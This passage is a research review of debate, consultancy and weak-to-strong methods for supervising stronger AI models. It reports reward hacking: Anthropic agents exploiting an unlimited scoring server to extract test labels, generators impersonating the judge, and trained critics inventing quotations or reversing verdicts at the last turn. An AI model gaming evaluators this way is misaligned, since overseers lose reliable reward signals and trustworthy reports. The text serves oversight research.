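Consultancy represents ordinary feedback poorly because the consultant must argue for a wrong answer half the time, while a model receiving ordinary feedback usually gives the answer it thinks is right. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes consultancy a weak baseline. They therefore also tested open consultancy, an idea from Fabien Roger, in which the consultant chooses its answer. In their new protocol, open debate, one debater chooses an answer and an equally strong opponent must defend the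 other. For these tests, they reused existing conversations in which a model's assigned answer matched the one it gave when asked directly.

On tasks with a hidden text, judges were more accurate overall in open consultancy than in open debate. On the other tasks, judges were about equally accurate in both. But in open consultancy, judges believed the consultant about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, they were slightly less accurate than in consultancy when the model chose the right answer, and much more accurate when it chose a wrong one.

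For training, how often the judge rejects wrong answers matters most. Suppose a strong model is right on 90% of questions and a judge always agrees with it. The judge is 90% accurate, but it rewards right and wrong answers equally, so training on its verdicts cannot teach the model which answers to avoid. Suppose another judge accepts 80% of the right answers and rejects 60% of the wrong ones. This judge is only 78% accurate, but right answers are rewarded 80% of the time and wrong ones 40% of the time, so training favours right answers. The open debate results are therefore more encouraging for debate than the overall accuracy suggests.

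Another improvement to the baseline, double consultancy, narrows debate's lead. Two consultants defend opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), by Samuel Arnesen and colleagues at NYU, reports 77% judge accuracy with this method, close to the result for debate. Either the debaters did not refute each other effectively or the judge gained little from the refutations, so the benefit of debate may have come mainly from showing the judge both sides.

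### Weak effects and reasons for optimism

DeepMind also found a smaller effect of persuasiveness. Debaters again had an advantage when defending the truth, but this advantage did not clearly grow with their skill. More persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts on tasks where the judge could not see the text, while on the other text tasks both ratings and accuracy varied little. Kenton and colleagues suggest that judges who cannot see the evidence depend more on the debaters. DeepMind also compared five debaters instead of 20, used single-round debates, and divided by 500 instead of 400 in its Elo formula, so the ratings are not comparable.

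In DeepMind's experiments, going from one round of debate to three did not significantly change the judge's accuracy. Khan and colleagues had also found no benefit from extra rounds, and their weaker judges became less accurate. Choosing the best of four arguments raised debaters' ratings at DeepMind but not the judge's accuracy. Kenton and colleagues call both DeepMind results mildly negative signs for debate, because later rounds let debaters answer each other and best-of-N selection is a substitute for training that takes less compute.

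They remain optimistic for two reasons. First, the debaters had no training in debate and might learn to use later rounds better. The theory predicts a truthful equilibrium only after such training. Second, developers train and select models largely for answering questions directly, which may give direct answering an advantage over judging a debate. The earlier study offers some support for this, since Khan and colleagues made GPT-3.5 a more accurate judge by fine-tuning it on 569 examples from human debates. That result was on QuALITY, however, so it does not show that better-trained judges would beat direct answering when nothing is hidden from them. Training the debaters could also make judges less accurate, because the dishonest debaters would improve too.

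### When a critic helps

Experiments with newer models give clearer results on tasks where nothing is hidden from the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. A strong model proposed a solution, and a critic using the same model said whether it agreed. A weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct. The baseline was open consultancy, so neither debate nor the baseline forced a model to defend an answer it thought was wrong.

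The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge cannot do well by approving everything. They also read samples of the judges' correct verdicts to see how often a judge had checked the solution for itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
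| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

Where debate helped, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. This kind of improvement matters for training. But the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

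Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps if the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and if the judge checks the critic's claims instead of repeating them. Neither condition held in the two pairs without a gain, so the data cannot separate the conditions' effects. Five pairs are also too few to establish a general rule. Elasky and colleagues do not explain DeepMind's mixed results this way, but the logic puzzles on which a judge ignored a correct objection are consistent with the need for a judge that checks the critic's claims.

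A single critique produced the whole gain, as with OpenAI's critique models, and rebuttals made no measurable difference. However, the critic was free to agree with the proposer and had no incentive to mislead. The experiment therefore shows that an independent second opinion helps, but provides little evidence about whether competition keeps debaters honest.

### Choosing answers that survive criticism

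The judge's accuracy matters only as a means to better answers from the strong model. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment measured the quality of those answers directly, selecting among many samples to imitate training. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, at a cost of about $500. A weaker judge scored the results.

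If N solutions are ranked by score from 1 (lowest) to N (highest), drawing n at random with replacement and keeping the best selects the solution of rank r with probability (r/N)^n − ((r−1)/N)^n. With 50 solutions, drawing ten raises the top solution's chance from 2% to 18%. The researchers could select critiques in the same way, favouring those that most lowered the judge's score, and then rank each solution by how well its score held up against them.

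On programming problems, stronger selection without a critic produced solutions that the judge rated higher but that were correct less often. Adding a critic stopped this. On an easier set of ARC puzzles, selection improved accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic. A rebuttal improved accuracy further on both tasks but lowered it on formal proofs, where allowing the proposer to reason for longer worked better than debate.

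This makes DeepMind's null result for best-of-N less discouraging. DeepMind selected more persuasive arguments for fixed answers and measured the judge's accuracy, whereas Arcadia Alignment selected the answers themselves. A judge that makes many mistakes can still improve a model if its scores favour correct answers on average.

Selecting stronger critiques added almost nothing, even though the prompts required the critic to attack every solution. As in the work by Elasky and colleagues, most of the benefit came from having a critic at all. The main comparison used only 28 questions, and the method could not detect small effects or show whether a model would learn a trick that fools the judge on many different questions. Testing for such tricks requires training the model. When Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did train models, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they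 found that an extra round helped to compensate for a weaker judge.

### Models in place of people

All these experiments assume that a weak model is a fair substitute for a person. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on ten little-known scientific and technological topics, with no hidden text. Judges chose between two statements, read a debate between copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (p = 0.028) but did not change significantly with consultancy (51.3% to 48.8%). The debate group started 10 points lower, so it had more room to improve, and its final accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

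With debate, the accuracy of model judges rose from 84.9% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2, but fell from 85.3% to 79.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 (not quite significant) and from 72.3% to 47.5% for the small Gemma-3-4B. The larger models already answered most questions correctly, leaving few errors for debate to correct. To simulate misinformed people, Carro and colleagues instructed half of the judges to hold a false belief about the topic. In that group, debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13% to 8%. But a model given such an instruction may just be following it, so its failure to change its answer is weak evidence of how it would handle a mistake of its own.

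## Experiments that train the stronger model

A supervisor's mistakes do more harm in training than in experiments with fixed models, because rewarding a wrong answer makes the model more likely to give similar ones. An error that was rare at the start can become common. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested what strong models learn from weak labels alone, while Anthropic, NYU and DeepMind have trained models to debate.

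### Learning from weak labels

At OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used small models as stand-ins for human supervisors.

1. They fine-tuned a small model, the supervisor, on correct labels and recorded its score.
2. The supervisor labelled new examples, making some mistakes, and the researchers fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on those labels.
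3. They fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of what the student could do with perfect supervision.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) combines the three scores:

PGR = (weak-to-strong score − weak score) / (ceiling − weak score)

Weak-to-strong experiments measure the student's accuracy. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the gap between the supervisor's score and the ceiling that the student closes. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 50%. A student that copied all of its supervisor's mistakes would have a PGR of zero.

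The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times the pretraining compute of the smallest. Students almost always outperformed their supervisors. On 22 language benchmarks, the PGR was often above 50% for the largest students. On chess puzzles, it could exceed 40% when the supervisor and student were close in size, but was near zero with the smallest supervisors. On the human preference data used to train ChatGPT's reward model, it was usually about 10%. This last task is the closest of the three to real alignment training, and Burns and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning from human feedback may work poorly for superhuman models without new methods.

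To discourage the student from copying its supervisor's mistakes, the researchers added a confidence loss, a term in the training objective that reinforces the student's own predictions even where they contradict the supervisor's labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%. But it slightly harmed smaller students, and no method the team tried worked on every task. Training a series of models of increasing size, each labelling examples for the next, helped with chess but did not help with reward modelling.

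When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the training data once. Stopping at peak accuracy would have added about 15 percentage points to the PGR on the language benchmarks, but finding the peak requires correct labels. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason why the student's improvement is limited. It proves that the student's error is at least the supervisor's error minus C√D, where D measures how much the two models disagree and C is a constant. Training on weak labels reduces D, which reduces how much the student can improve on its supervisor.

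Burns and colleagues concede that their experiments differ from the real problem in two ways that could make the results too optimistic. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, so they may copy human errors more easily than these students copied the errors of small models, although larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors. Second, the pretraining data contained human-level examples of many of these tasks, so the students may already have had the relevant knowledge in an accessible form. A model's superhuman knowledge might be harder to bring out, because nobody would have written it down.

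### Automating the search for methods

Anthropic had its own models search for better weak-to-strong methods. Wen and colleagues gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents a weak model with 0.5 billion parameters and a strong one with 4 billion, both from the Qwen family. The task was to predict which of two chat responses people preferred. Two researchers had reached a PGR of 0.23 after seven days of tuning four existing methods. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours at a cost of about $18,000.

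The agents could submit unlimited predictions to a server that returned the PGR, and they found several ways to exploit it. They tried many random seeds and kept the best. They also extracted correct labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. On a mathematics task, an agent ignored the weak model and chose the most common answer to each problem, which was usually right. On a coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Anthropic says that it detected and disqualified such entries, but Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents were still tuning their methods on the test set because scoring was unlimited.

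Results on other tasks are therefore better evidence than the 0.97. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, the latter about double the human baseline. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened coding performance. The researchers could adjust the methods' settings for the new tasks but not change their components.

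A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system produced a 0.5-point improvement, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary says the trial tested the agents' most effective method, which had a PGR of 0.97, but Wen and colleagues say it used a different one, which had a PGR of 0.78 on the original task. That method estimates how often the weak model errs on different kinds of examples, uses the strong model's predictions to correct the labels, and then trains the strong model on the corrected labels. On the production data, the strong model's predictions were too weak a signal to correct much. It is still unknown how well the 0.97 method would work at that scale.

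The search also depended on correct labels, since the server used them to calculate the PGR. It is therefore a way to find methods on tasks with known answers, in the hope that they will also work where nobody knows the answers. In a later project, Anthropic had Claude agents reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and sycophancy, and found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts.

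### Early attempts to train debaters

Debate training tries to improve the supervision itself. In an early attempt at Anthropic, described in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan (2023) trained a version of Claude 2 to argue for each of two answers to a question about a QuALITY story hidden from the judge. The two arguments were independent, so neither side could respond to the other. Reinforcement learning rewarded whichever argument the judge preferred, while the judge trained on the correct answers. Over 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, compared with about 67% for a judge that saw no arguments. The improvement seems to have come from training the judge, because stronger debaters did not clearly raise accuracy.

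The NYU study *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* trained the debaters while keeping the judge fixed. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model wrote pairs of speeches for the same side of a debate, and the researchers trained it to favour the speech that left the judge more confident in that side. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, already fine-tuned on human verdicts. Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, although it did not reward the debaters for accuracy. Training consultants in the same way produced no improvement.

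Trained debaters used 96% more quoted words than before training. Consultants quoted less and repeated themselves, and their success with the training judge carried over less well to an untrained GPT-4o judge, which suggests that they had learned to exploit the training judge. Judges were just as accurate after one round of debate, when neither side had replied to the other, as after two, so competition seems to have helped by improving the opening arguments.

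OpenAI tried a related approach in which the judge also learns. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained one model in two roles on grade-school mathematics problems. It earned rewards for convincing a much smaller model, the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on a mixture that included the latest solutions.

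The researchers then gave people 45 seconds to check each solution. When training rewarded only correct answers, the model became accurate but its solutions became much harder to check. Training with the game improved the accuracy of the helpful solutions, though less than training for correctness alone did, and kept them as easy to check as at the start. Training both the model and the verifier required known answers, so the experiment is evidence about making solutions checkable, but not about supervising tasks without known answers.

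### DeepMind's training experiment

DeepMind published its debate training results in August 2026. Kenton and colleagues compared debate with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model trains on rewards from an AI judge. They wanted to know whether a critic reduces reward hacking, where a model earns more reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task better.

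1. The generator, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, reasons privately about a competition-style mathematics problem and writes a solution.
2. The same model, now acting as the critic, reads the solution and writes a critique. The limit was 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. This judge is frozen, meaning that it does not change during training.
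4. If the share of votes for the generator is r, the generator earns r and the critic earns 1 − r. Six votes out of eight give them 0.75 and 0.25.

The RLAIF baseline leaves out the critic. A third condition rewards the generator for matching the known answer and serves as an approximate ceiling. In the other two conditions, the researchers used the known answers only to measure results. Unlike the debaters at NYU, the generator never has to defend an answer that someone else chose.

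With RLAIF, reward kept rising while accuracy on new problems peaked and then fell. The generator learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and was doing so about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training. The judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Kenton and colleagues found that the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth declined steadily. With debate, the correlation stayed stable for much longer, and the generator's accuracy remained near its peak.

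| Training reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge alone (RLAIF) | 72.6% |
| AI judge with a critic (debate) | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

Debate's stability matters more than the two-point difference in peak accuracy because, without an answer key, a developer cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and would probably train for too long. Some of the stability might come from slower training, since debate used a quarter of the learning rate and spent half of each batch on the critic. However, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through, so slower training had not simply delayed a decline. The evidence for a higher peak comes from four debate runs and three RLAIF runs. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is higher, but note that their method overstates confidence because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

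The researchers then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. With this judge, RLAIF led to hacking sooner. Adding a critic slowed the hacking, and letting the generator rebut the critic slowed it further. With the rebuttal, accuracy nearly matched that of ordinary debate with the normal judge. This offers some support for DeepMind's earlier suggestion that trained debaters might make better use of extra rounds, though only with the weakened judge. It is unclear why the rebuttals helped, since they often consisted of capital letters and accusations against the critic.

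The researchers also matched generators and critics from different points in training. They saw no clear sign of the cycling between honesty and lying that Irving and colleagues had warned of in 2018.

### Critics that exploit the judge

The critic's behaviour is the weakest part of these results. It learned to point out real gaps in solutions, but also to quibble about the wording of problems and to use bold type and capitals. It did this even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, because it received more reward when the judge rejected them. With the weakened judge, it often invented quotations from the solution. In preliminary runs without word limits, the critic won almost every debate and the generator's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will usually end in judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. But a tight word limit can prevent a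 critic from explaining a subtle error.

In a post about the work, Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a defence attorney, who makes the strongest case regardless of the truth. They accept that the critic may lie, as long as the generator's solutions improve. This works only while correct solutions earn more reward than wrong ones, and they stop doing so if the critic always wins.

The judge appears to be part of the problem. In a separate test, the researchers trained only the critic, using known answers. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but improved slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth. A judge also often failed to use a correct objection in DeepMind's 2024 experiments.

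Critics exploited the judge more seriously in Wells, Velja and colleagues' *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (2026). They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model as both proposer and critic, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge. On competition mathematics, training with debate made the proposer more accurate than training with the judge alone, but less accurate than training with rewards based on known answers. The judge also rejected correct solutions increasingly often. In the four-turn version, the critic learned to call a solution correct in its first critique and then call it wrong in its last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. A stronger judge delayed this pattern but did not prevent it.

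Accuracy could still improve because the training method compared each solution's reward with the average for other attempts at the same problem. A judge that starts giving all of them lower scores can still score the better ones higher than the rest. Wells and colleagues warn that the plotted results come from one random seed, and that they put more work into the debate prompts than the baseline prompts.

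Kenton and colleagues emphasise that the problems they used were harder and left more room for improvement in both solving and criticising. Wells and colleagues also allowed longer turns, with a limit of 768 tokens, or several hundred words, compared with at most 150 words at DeepMind. Critics at DeepMind also dominated when they could write at length, so the two studies disagree less than their headline findings suggest. Wells and colleagues mainly blame the rules, which reward the critic only for rejections and give it the last word. They propose penalising spurious critiques or having both sides make their final statements simultaneously.

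It is also unclear whether the critic needs training at all. In DeepMind's preliminary experiments, debate with a fixed critic did no better than RLAIF, and Kenton and colleagues conclude that training the critic together with the model it critiques is essential. But Arcadia Alignment gained almost nothing by selecting stronger critiques, and Wells and colleagues mention forthcoming work from the same group suggesting that a fixed critic may do better than a trained one. If that holds, competition would explain little of debate's benefit.

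### Comparing recovered gaps

DeepMind summarises its gain in peak accuracy as 45% of the performance gap recovered. The calculation starts from the RLAIF result:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

Burns and colleagues start from the weak supervisor's own score. Kenton and colleagues also report that the judge solved 66.70% of the new problems itself. Using this as the lower reference score gives two figures that are not in their paper:

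- Debate: (74.74 − 66.70) / (77.30 − 66.70) ≈ 76%
- RLAIF: (72.63 − 66.70) / (77.30 − 66.70) ≈ 56%

The same debate result can therefore count as 45% or 76%. Even the 76% is not equivalent to a figure from Burns and colleagues, who trained their supervisors for the task on correct labels, whereas DeepMind did not train its judge for the task. The 45% is also sensitive to small errors because the gap is narrow, and a baseline one point higher would reduce it to 30%.

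Other studies use the same term for still other comparisons:

| Study | Lower reference score | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Judge without help | Judge that reads the story | About 60% |
| Burns and colleagues | Weak supervisor | Student trained on correct labels | About 10% to nearly 80% |
| Wen and colleagues | Weak supervisor | Student trained on correct labels | 23% (people), 97% (agents) |
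| Kenton and colleagues | Generator trained with RLAIF | Generator trained on known answers | 45% |

Khan et al. measured the accuracy of a judge, while the other three measured the trained model. Burns et al. and Wen et al. used the same formula but different models and tasks. PGR figures from different papers therefore cannot be ranked, and Anthropic's 97% is not evidence that its method is better than DeepMind's debate training.
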